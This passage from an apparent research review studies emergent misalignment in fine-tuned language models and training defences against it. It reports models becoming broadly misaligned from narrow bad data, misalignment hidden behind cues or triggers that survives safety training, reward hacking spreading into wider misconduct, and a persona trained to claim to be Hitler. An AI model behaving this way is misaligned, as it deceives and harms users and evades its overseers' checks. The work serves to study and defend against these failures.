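The model still became broadly misaligned when the researchers mixed in good advice on other subjects, even when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the examples. General misalignment reached zero only when they diluted the bad advice one to twelve, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

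What worked was a direct penalty on changes outside medicine. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one in another domain, such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. Training then minimised

L = L_medical + kD.

Here L_medical is the cross-entropy loss on the bad medical answers. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original chat model's on the parallel examples, and *k* sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the network could represent the narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning did not produce it.

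Some models trained with weaker penalties appeared to be only narrowly misaligned, because they gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made, these models became broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning had evidently moved them toward broad misalignment, but not far enough to show in their answers.

The researchers also got a narrow model by training repeatedly on very few examples. About four examples were few enough for the smallest adapter they tried, and 15 to 25 were few enough for a larger one. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. Still, the result resembles what Nguyen and Reddy found in small transformers, which memorised short lists of items and learned a general rule only when there were too many items to memorise in time.

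### Efficiency and stability

The researchers made three pairs of broad and narrow solutions, changing only the 24th of the model's 48 layers each time. One pair used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activations. The other two used LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. One adapter had rank 1, which restricts it to a single direction of change, and the other had rank 32.

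To compare the efficiency of the broad and narrow solutions, the researchers scaled each solution's learned parameters by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical training data at each scale. The broad solution usually needed smaller parameters to reach its lowest loss. It also fitted the data better, with a lower minimum loss than the narrow solution.

To compare stability, they replaced the learned parameters *x* with

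x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where *y* is random noise at right angles to *x*. At ε = 0.6, for example, the new parameters keep 80% of the original and add 60% of the noise. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution in all three pairs.

The researchers also removed the penalty from models that had learned the narrow solution and continued training them. Both the steering vectors and the adapters drifted back to the broad solution, and the models became generally misaligned. Adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made it narrow, but this result is less informative because the penalty strongly favors the narrow solution.

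One objection is that the comparison of losses was unfair. The narrow model had to satisfy an extra requirement, so we would expect it to fit the medical data worse, and some other narrow solution might fit better. The drift back to the broad solution is harder to dismiss. Once the penalty was removed, training on medical examples alone undid the narrow solution, so no barrier in the loss was holding it in place. A better narrow solution might still exist that training does not reach.

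These measurements concern small weights, low loss and resistance to noise. They do not directly measure how soon each solution forms, which needs checkpoints.

### The cost of an imperfect condition

The rule "give bad advice" might be simpler than "give bad advice if the question is medical" because it has no condition. It is less clear why the simpler rule should fit purely medical data better, since both rules call for the same answers there. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model applies the condition imperfectly, and that cross-entropy heavily penalizes its failures.

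Suppose a model with the simple rule gives the bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.5 on every question. Its loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. A second model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6 when it classifies the question as medical and 0.01 when it does not. If it misses one medical question in ten, its average probability is 0.54, which is higher than the first model's, but its average loss is 0.92 because the loss on each missed question is 4.61. It would have to miss fewer than 4.5% of the questions to have a lower average loss than the first model.

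A critic of this explanation doubted that a capable model would miss so many medical questions. Language models are good at recognising them, and could treat doubtful cases as medical without also giving unrelated bad answers, such as saying they would invite Hitler to dinner. One reply was that the condition can raise the loss even if it never fails outright. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and a model that is 95% sure it is medical, and so calls for bad advice, has to hedge. With the figures above, a hedged answer would have a probability of 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.48, for a loss of 0.74 instead of 0.69. Gradient training responds to small differences like this one.

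If this explanation is right, a narrow model should be less confident in its bad answers the less medical a question seems, though this prediction is still a conjecture. The explanation also depends on a single adjustment being able to make the model do something like "give bad advice", and on the same adjustment changing its opinions about Hitler. Pretraining may have created this link, since text in which somebody gives malicious medical advice but is otherwise decent is presumably rare compared with text in which a villain is malicious throughout. Soligo and colleagues report that the broad direction influences the model's predictions for pretraining text more than the narrow one does, which fits this account.

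### Looking for a narrow solution by other routes

If the broad solution is the easiest way to fit the narrow data, models that fit the data better should also be more misaligned elsewhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, with several models and narrow datasets. In most cases, broad misalignment rose roughly linearly as the logarithm of the loss fell.

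They also looked for exceptions to this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, which change the size of the training steps over time. Some schedules shrank the steps smoothly, some restarted from large steps, and others cycled up and down. If a schedule led to a narrow solution, its model would be better aligned than another model despite having a lower training loss. The researchers recorded the largest such advantage in alignment on a scale of 0 to 100.

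The difference was 16 to 17 points on a set of 24 questions, but 1.5 points for alignment and 2.1 for harmlessness on a set of 320 questions about harm. The apparent exceptions were mostly noise from having too few questions. On the larger set, lower training loss went with lower alignment (a correlation of 0.84).

This search is limited because the schedules only changed how training moved through the same loss, whereas the KL penalty changed the loss itself, and different schedules often had very similar training curves. The search makes it less likely that the broad result was an accident of one training recipe, but it cannot rule out that training could reach a narrow solution.

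Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned on two datasets of real chemistry questions from a public forum, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the lowest-rated. Both caused broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated answers caused more. Some of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning weakening earlier safety training, which could happen even with good data, rather than from the model learning a concept of badness from bad examples.

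### Which appears first in the checkpoints

Schreiber and Goldstein controlled for this degradation by comparing each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code. They tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. To measure broad misalignment, they had each model complete 240 sentences three times each, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had another model score the completions.

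The effect was much less common than earlier work had suggested. It appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both of their training runs, and three more showed it in one. The two consistent models were very large, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters.

In the seven open-model runs that did become misaligned, the models learned the narrow skill first. The researchers saved checkpoints throughout the 40 or so training steps and, for each run, found the last one at which the model was not detectably more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. By then, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task (range 75% to 100%). One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% after eight steps, and its misalignment rose sharply afterwards.

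By contrast, all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became broadly misaligned early, at 38.6% of task progress on average. However, many of the unfinished sentences used to test for broad misalignment concerned harm and people's safety, which reckless medical advice also involves. The test may therefore have partly measured the trained behaviour itself.

Schreiber and Goldstein describe two patterns at the ends of a spectrum. In "Solve-Then-Generalize" learning, the model masters the task before the behaviour spreads. In "Generalize-First" learning, the two develop together, as if the model were learning something like "be deceptive" and the task were a special case. They saw the second pattern in two runs trained on code when they measured truthfulness instead of misalignment. At the last checkpoint before its truthfulness fell detectably, one model had learned 5.9% of the task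 and the other had made no measurable progress.

A single broad trait could produce the same timing as the insecure-code results, even though they seem to favour the heuristics-first argument. Suppose fine-tuning strengthens only one trait, of strength *a*, and the model writes insecure code with probability σ(a − 2) and gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions with probability σ(a − 6). The second probability is lower because those questions are further from the model's training data.

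| Strength of the trait | Writes insecure code | Misaligned on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | 88% | 12% |
| 6 | 98% | 50% |

Someone who tested this model at a strength of 2 would probably conclude that it had partly learned a narrow skill and nothing else. The broad trait would seem to develop later, even though the model never learned anything narrow.

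Researchers could check this with the test that showed the medical models only seemed narrow. They would take an early checkpoint that writes insecure code but otherwise seems well behaved, and scale up the changes fine-tuning has made. If the model became broadly misaligned, that would mean the broad trait had been growing from the start. If it only wrote less secure code, the narrow skill would have come first.

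Schreiber and Goldstein report related evidence from adversarial prompts, which try to draw out misaligned answers. On these prompts, the early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as badly as the version trained on secure code, which suggests that it had little hidden broad misalignment. But the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version. The order of narrow and broad changes may differ between models, even when the models show the same delay on ordinary questions.

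### How far the trait reaches

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment weakens with distance from the training data, which is an assumption behind the table. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded its activations for the training prompts and for 822 test prompts from real conversations. They defined a test prompt's distance as one minus the cosine similarity between its activations and the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they scored how harmful the model's answers were.

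Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. The correlation would be weaker for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts. They also reported the layer with the best result, though they found the pattern in many layers.

A model that had learned to be bad in all situations should be about equally bad whether or not a question resembles its fine-tuning data. These models were bad on a broad range of questions, but how bad they were varied with that resemblance. Their behavior fell somewhere between a rule to be bad always and a rule to be bad only under certain conditions. How broad the trait appears also depends partly on which questions researchers ask.

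Li and colleagues found that the format of the training data also affected misalignment. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Misalignment was 52.5% lower on average with the code format. This fits the results on distance, because questions put to an assistant look more like requests for advice than like unfinished functions.

Li and colleagues also dispute whether there is one general direction of misalignment. Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different bad data converge on the same direction. But in Olmo-3.1-32B, another open-weight model, Li and colleagues found that the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), while those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from a model trained on medical advice cut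 its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%. Which broad solution is easiest to learn seems to depend on the kind of data, so pretraining may have supplied several.

Surface features of the training data can also distort results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. They also found that a sudden turn in the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.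 A change in weights is therefore poor evidence of when a broad trait appears, unless behavioural tests show a change at the same time.

### Broad misalignment from reward hacking

In the experiments so far, the training data contained the bad answers, but in reinforcement learning a model has to come up with the bad behaviour itself. Dubiński and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on models that learned to reward hack in realistic training environments. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. As the models learned to reward hack, they also became misaligned in ways that went beyond the hacks.

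The tasks rewarded the hacks, so the wider misalignment was presumably a by-product of learning them. The same updates could produce both if the model learns cheating as part of a general character, but if it learns only a few tricks for particular tests, there is no such reason to expect its behaviour to change elsewhere. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by checking whether misbehaviour in other tasks begins with the first successful hacks or only once hacking is routine.

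MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models safety training based on human feedback. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions towards an objective. The safety training had narrowed the trait to some situations without removing it.

### Misalignment behind a trigger

To study this narrowing, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual eight questions. In one condition, a system prompt told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, which made the question look a little like the programming tasks.

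Some models were also trained on insecure code first and helpful conversations afterwards. Others were trained on requests for insecure code for teaching purposes, and the cue for these models was a note about preparing class materials.

| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
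| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

When ordinary conversations made up ten per cent of the training data, that was enough to make GPT-4o look aligned without the cue. In the medical experiment, good advice made up five sixths of the data, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. The two experiments used different models and different harmless data, so the comparison is loose, but an imperfect condition could explain the difference. Programming tasks look very different from ordinary conversation, so a model can easily learn to behave differently in each. Bad medical advice looks much like other advice, so the condition is harder to learn and the broad solution keeps its advantage.

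A model can also learn a condition easily when two kinds of example have the same form, as long as some feature clearly separates them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

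Models can learn crude conditions. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 trained on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, under a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time with the training prompt and almost never without a system prompt. They also did so at substantial rates when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters, which suggests that they were responding to the prompt's words more than to its instruction. This partly supports the claim that learned conditions misfire, but here the conditions were too easy to trigger, whereas the medical explanation depends on conditions failing to trigger when they should.

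These models are misaligned only when the cue is present, but their misalignment then extends beyond programming to many subjects that the training data never mentioned. GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone partly showed the same pattern, since its rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompt resembled a programming task. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training lowers the loss in two ways at once, by shifting the model's general tendencies and by attaching tendencies to particular contexts.

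So whether training favours the broad solution depends on what else is in the training data. If every example shows bad behaviour, learning to behave badly only under certain conditions adds complexity without improving the fit to the data. Once some examples show good behaviour, a model that behaves badly everywhere fits those examples poorly, and it will learn the condition if it can easily tell the two kinds of example apart.

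### A broad trait, but perhaps not a goal

Emergent misalignment is a counterexample to the idea that dispositions always start narrow and widen. But it and InstructGPT's ability to follow French instructions are both much weaker evidence about a network trained from random weights, because pretraining had already supplied the concepts involved. The comparison between the broad and narrow solutions therefore leaves out the difficulty of learning those concepts.

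There is also little sign that the trait is outcome-directed. The tests mostly record what a model says in reply to a question, and a model can sound like a villain without comparing the results of its answers. Some researchers describe the change as a shift in persona, the character that a model plays as an assistant. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models differ from models prompted to be evil. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the prompted ones. Individual prompted models ranged widely, from −0.66 to 0.69, but the result suggests that fine-tuning does more than switch on a ready-made character. A partial or uneven change of character could still explain the results.

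A model with a habit of giving harmful advice and a model with a goal of causing harm should answer differently when bad advice would do no damage. Researchers could test this by asking whether to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, with and without a remark from the user that he always does the opposite of what the model recommends. A model with the habit would recommend the dose both times. Only a model with the goal should switch from recommending the dose to advising against it when the remark is added. Researchers need both versions of the question because a well-behaved model that ignored the remark would also advise against the dose.

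## How curriculum and reward design change what forms

Including examples of good behaviour in a fine-tuning set can confine bad behaviour to certain contexts, because the model fits the mixed data better if it learns when each behaviour applies. Developers can also change what is easy to learn by choosing which steps to reward, which situations to train on and which terms to add to the loss. The same kind of choice can favour a narrow habit or a broad disposition, depending on the details.

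### Reward shaping

If the tidying robot earns reward only when a toy lands in the chest, it may wait a long time for its first success. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide it there, but the robot may learn to collect those rewards instead. In a 1998 case, researchers trained an agent to ride a bicycle and gave it a bonus for making progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

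Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to bonuses that lack a particular form. In a bonus of the safe form, the designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the robot is to the chest. As the notes *Inverse RL* set it out, the bonus for moving from *s* to *s′* is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

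where γ is the discount rate. Over an episode these bonuses cancel. After three moves, they add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the robot did on the way. Every policy loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

Suppose the robot is at the door with a toy. It can put the toy on a shelf for a reward of 4, or walk to the middle of the room and then put it in the chest for a reward of 10. The discount rate is 0.9, and the potential is 2 at the door and 6 in the middle of the room.

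| Plan | Original rewards | Original total | Rewards with shaping | Total with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the room, then chest | 0, then 10 | 9 | 3.4, then 4 | 7 |
| Shelf | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The chest is better by 5 either way. Walking back and forth between the door and the middle forever was worth 0 and is now worth −2. If the designer had instead given a bonus of 3 for each arrival in the middle, pacing would be worth 15.8 and using the chest only 12.

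This guarantee doesn't cover the order of learning. Suppose the robot stores a value for each action, starting at 0. After each action, it moves that action's value a tenth of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. After trying each first step once, the unshaped robot values the shelf at 0.4 and the step towards the chest at 0, so it prefers the shelf. The shaped robot values them at 0.2 and 0.34, so it prefers the step towards the chest. Both would eventually settle on the chest if they kept exploring, but the unshaped robot would first form a habit of going to the shelf. For an agent of this kind, shaping has the same effect as adding each state's potential to the starting values of the actions available there.

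With REINFORCE, shaping has a weaker effect. It lowers the total reward from each state onwards by Φ(s), whichever action the agent took there, so it changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction.

The potential also determines which kind of behaviour has an early advantage. A potential based on closeness to the toy chest favours a habit that works only in nurseries. One based on the room's tidiness would reward progress in all twenty kinds of room, and so would favour a broader behaviour.

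*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any bonus not in this form may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running robot, notes that research on potential-based shaping has reported faster learning, mostly in grid worlds and other small problems. Most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses, which don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

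### Sparse and dense reward

Shaping makes rewards denser, so an agent receives them at more steps. Sparse rewards occur in only a few states, so an agent has to look further ahead to find them, which might favour planning over responses that bring immediate reward.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, built this idea into a measure. They ask how likely a policy would be if somebody had drawn a sparse reward at random and trained an agent on it, and compare this with the same probability for a dense reward:

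G(π) = P(π | sparse) / P(π | dense) = p / (1 − p).

Here *p* is the probability that a policy came from a sparse reward, as estimated by a classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy. A policy with *p* = 0.8 scores 4.

Xu and Rivera tried a similar comparison on Llama-2-7B. They trained some copies on school mathematics with a loss on every token of each answer, and others with a loss on a single random token. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their activations. The classifier still separated the groups when applied to models trained on a different set of mathematics problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens per answer in between.

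So sparse training leaves a recognisable trace. The objection is that the measure assumes what it is meant to test, because it defines a goal-directed policy as one that probably came from a sparse reward. A classifier could recognise sparse training perfectly even if none of the models, sparsely trained or not, compared outcomes. The language-model test is especially far from planning, since a model that imitates one token in an answer does not have a more distant outcome to pursue than one that imitates every token. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the ground truth is hard to establish, and treat the classifier's success on new data as preliminary evidence.

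Another test used random environments with ten states and four actions. The classifier separated policies that were optimal for some reward from random ones, mainly by whether they chose actions that kept them in the same state. This shows that reward-seeking policies behave differently from random ones, but the test didn't compare sparse rewards with dense ones.

A sparse reward does not guarantee outcome-directed behaviour. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had been rewarded only for opening chests hoarded keys. Sparse rewards also make successes rarer, which can leave an agent with nothing to learn from. A better test would train matched agents on sparse and dense versions of one task, then, at successive checkpoints, devalue the outcome and block the usual route to it.

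### Choosing levels by regret

Developers can also change an agent's training environments without changing its reward. In the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, ordinary training picked levels at random, so levels with the cheese away from the corner appeared only as often as the generator produced them. The alternative picks levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that it earns much less reward than it could. The aim is a minimax-regret policy, which minimizes the highest regret an adversary could cause by choosing the mixture of levels.

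An agent that always goes to the corner has zero regret on levels where the cheese is there and high regret on levels where it isn't. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of generated levels, and the agent loses one point on each of those. If levels are selected at random, it loses an average of 0.01 points per level. If selection by regret raises the share to 50%, the average loss rises to 0.5 points, and the agent has much more to gain by going to the cheese.

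Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best possible return on any distribution of these levels. If the policy can see which level it is in, some policy has no regret on any of them, so a near-optimal policy has a regret of at most ε on each. Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would not work as well, because it would favor mazes with no route to the cheese, where every policy scores zero. Regret on those mazes is also zero, so an adversary looking for high regret ignores them.

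Practical methods only approximate this. They store levels and train most on those where the agent's estimated regret is high. One method reuses only levels that the random generator produced, while another, ACCEL, also makes altered copies. To estimate regret, the researchers used either the highest return the agent had achieved on the level or the true maximum, calculated by solving the maze.

Random selection produced the intended behaviour only when about 10% of levels separated the two goals, or about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method produced it at 1%, and some did at lower shares. ACCEL with the true maximum succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When there were no levels separating the goals to copy, it succeeded only if its alterations could create them.

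But in the keys-and-chests task, ACCEL did worse than random selection when it had to estimate the maximum return. Levels with many keys and few chests rarely produced a high return by chance, so the best recorded return was too low an estimate. The agent therefore seemed to have little regret on the levels that would have corrected it. All these methods also need an accurate reward in unusual situations. For example, a robot's makers could not use greenhouses to correct its idea of tidiness if they scored its behavior there wrongly.

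Choosing levels by regret might not stop the wrong habit from forming first. An untrained agent does badly on every level, so its regret is not noticeably higher on levels with the cheese outside the corner. Its regret becomes higher on those levels once it can reliably reach the corner. The researchers measured how often their methods chose such levels during training, but they tested the agents' goals only after training, so an agent that ended with the right goal may have had the wrong one earlier.

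### The order of tasks

In Brown and Young's two-stage experiments, swapping the order of two goals changed an agent's final preferences when the goals shared a feature. Agents that had trained on a larger number of distinct features also went on to pursue more kinds of objects. A curriculum of unrelated goals may therefore widen what an agent pursues, while one that keeps a feature constant strengthens the agent's preference for that feature and weakens its preferences for others.

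Other work on curricula measures how well the agent performs. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (2025) considers sequences of practice tasks that prepare an agent for a target task, such as Sokoban levels in which the player and box start further and further from the target square. In one example, a later practice task overwrites what an earlier one taught, and the agent then earns only 0.5 on the target task, less than it would have earned without the later practice. Even useful tasks therefore need to come in the right order. However, a fall in performance doesn't show whether the agent's goal has changed. Testing that would require checking what the agent pursues after each task.

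Developers can also change the reward partway through training. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a maze agent normally for two thirds of its 75 million steps, with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. They then showed recordings of the agent to GPT-4 Turbo, which identified in 80% of queries that training had not distinguished the cheese from its location. GPT-4 Turbo also compared pairs of recordings from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. For the last third of training, the agent learned from this new reward in the original mazes.

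The researchers varied the size of the region that held the cheese in training. In seven of these settings, the new reward improved performance on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and in three it matched the original reward. The gain was largest with a region of size 4, and there was none with a region of size 1, where the cheese never moved. It seems possible to correct a habit late in training if the training mazes sometimes reveal it. But the researchers always introduced the new reward at the same point, so the experiment doesn't show whether an earlier change would have worked better.

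### Defences during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on one bad behaviour can cause others. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compares several ways to prevent this in Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice. An ideal defence would still let the model learn the narrow behaviour, since a defence that blocks it may also block harmless new skills.

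- **Divergence penalty:** The loss includes the KL divergence between the new and original models' predictions on the fine-tuning data.
- **Feature-space distance:** The loss includes the squared distance between the two models' activations.
- **Preventative steering:** During training, the researchers add a direction associated with "evil" answers to the activations, then remove it afterwards. The model can fit the bad examples with less change to its weights.
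- **Interleaved data:** Ordinary helpful conversations, equal to 5% of the fine-tuning set, appear among the bad examples.

The researchers also selected conversations that would be especially useful for interleaving. They looked for answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, and filtered out refusals. The first three columns below show results for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four bad datasets. The last two show results for harmless tasks: arithmetic in which plus and times swap meanings, and reinforcement learning on school mathematics with a smaller model.

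| Defence | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Incoherent answers | Swapped arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 30.0% | 90.7% |
| Divergence penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0% | 87.7% |
| Feature-space distance | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% | 29.4% | Not reported |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 34.9% | 38.3% |
| Interleaved data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 28.5% | 91.3% |
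| Interleaved data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 36.1% | Not reported |

The divergence penalty discourages any departure from the original model, harmful or not. It completely prevented the model from learning the swapped arithmetic, but it did not hurt a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. By contrast, the penalty used to train the narrow medical model applied only outside medicine, so the model could still change its medical answers. Penalizing distance between activations had almost no effect at any strength tested.

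Preventative steering left the least broad misalignment but badly hurt performance in reinforcement learning. The smaller model solved 66.3% of the mathematics problems before any training, but only 38.3% after training with strong steering. One likely reason is that a model in reinforcement learning has to find good answers itself, and steering was distorting its activations while it did so.

Interleaved data preserved the narrow behaviour best, as we would expect if good examples teach a model when to behave badly. Selecting the conversations requires scoring a large pool once. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that this would add about 1% to the computation if a provider spread it over 100 fine-tuning runs. The extra examples add another 5%.

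Good advice helped the medical model described earlier much less, and interleaving also helped less in a larger model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice with 5% random conversations still showed 11.3% broad misalignment, compared with 35.4% without a defence. Most of these scores come from single runs, and all describe finished models. A model with a low misalignment score on general questions can still be misaligned when a cue is present. Dubiński and colleagues found such misalignment even in models whose training data contained only 5% insecure code.

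### Instructions that explain away the behaviour

Inoculation prompting leaves unwanted answers in the training data but adds an instruction to produce them, which developers remove when they use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits from this data. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals.

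Tan and colleagues suggest that instructing a model to show a trait during training makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. This resembles deliberate gradient starvation. If an instruction to be malicious raises the probability of a bad answer from 0.05 to 0.6, the learning signal falls from 0.95 to 0.4. The model still learns from the remaining signal, but it does so with the instruction present, so it may attach the behaviour to that context.

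An inoculation instruction has to describe the trait it is meant to suppress. Training with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment that came from insecure code, though the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention flawed code had no such effect. In another test, a model first learned that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Training with "You are Bob" then inoculated it against speaking Spanish, although the equivalent instruction for a character who used capitals had a weaker effect.

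Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions work better if they strongly bring out the behaviour before training. This may explain why the method's effect depended on model size in the tests by Kaczér and colleagues. It reduced broad misalignment only from 18.8% to 11.5% in the smaller model, but from 30.3% to 4.5% in the larger one. In the larger model it also lowered narrow misalignment, from 44.4% to 31.7%. It did not hurt learning on the harmless tasks.

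Tan and colleagues also tracked the two habits during training, which most studies of these defences don't do. They measured how likely Qwen2.5-7B was to give each of ten fixed responses under a neutral instruction. When Spanish was inoculated, the probability of English responses in capitals quickly became very high, while that of Spanish responses without capitals soon stopped rising. The inoculated habit therefore never took hold under the neutral instruction, rather than forming and then fading. The test covered two simple habits, and broad misalignment might develop differently.

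The main drawback is that prompts can still bring out the trait. Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" could bring out broad misalignment in a model inoculated against insecure code. As in the Hitler experiment, an instruction with the opposite meaning can act as a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues found that the problem was smaller, but still present, when the model had generated the training answers itself or when the data included reasoning.

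*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word instead of an ordinary description. Every instruction containing the word raised misalignment, and negating the instruction often failed to prevent this. The model had mostly linked the behaviour to the word rather than to the meaning of the sentence. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a further step that trains the model to give its normal answers when the inoculation instruction appears again.

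Inoculation therefore tends to produce a narrower disposition, tied to a crude cue. A developer may want this if the trait is harmful, but the robot's makers would want the opposite for tidiness.

### Training choices and checkpoint evidence

| Training choice | What it makes cheaper | Evidence | Checkpoint study of what forms first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Steps that raise the potential, for agents that learn from value estimates | Ng and colleagues: the best policy stays the same | None here; the change in order comes from a worked example |
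| Sparse reward | Possibly looking further ahead, though successes are rarer | Xu and Rivera: classifiers recognise sparse training | No |
| Selecting levels by regret | The intended goal, compared with a cue that usually agrees with it | Abdel Sadek and colleagues: works with fewer distinguishing levels, if regret estimates are good | No; goals tested only at the end |
| Order of goals | Features the agent already pursues | Brown and Young: order matters when goals share a feature | Partly; agents tested after one stage and after two |
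| New reward late in training | Going to the cheese instead of the corner | Nait El Barj and Sautory: better in seven settings | No |
| Divergence penalty | Staying close to the original model | Kaczér and colleagues: little broad misalignment, but some new skills blocked | No |
| Feature-space distance | Keeping the original activations | Kaczér and colleagues: almost no effect | No |
| Preventative steering | Fitting bad examples without acquiring the broad trait | Kaczér and colleagues: effective, but harmful in reinforcement learning | No |
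| Interleaved data | Limiting bad behaviour to its own domain | Kaczér and colleagues: narrow behaviour kept, most broad misalignment removed | No |
| Inoculation prompting | Tying a trait to an instruction | Tan and colleagues: trait suppressed without the instruction, but easy to bring back | Yes for Spanish and capitals; not for broad misalignment |
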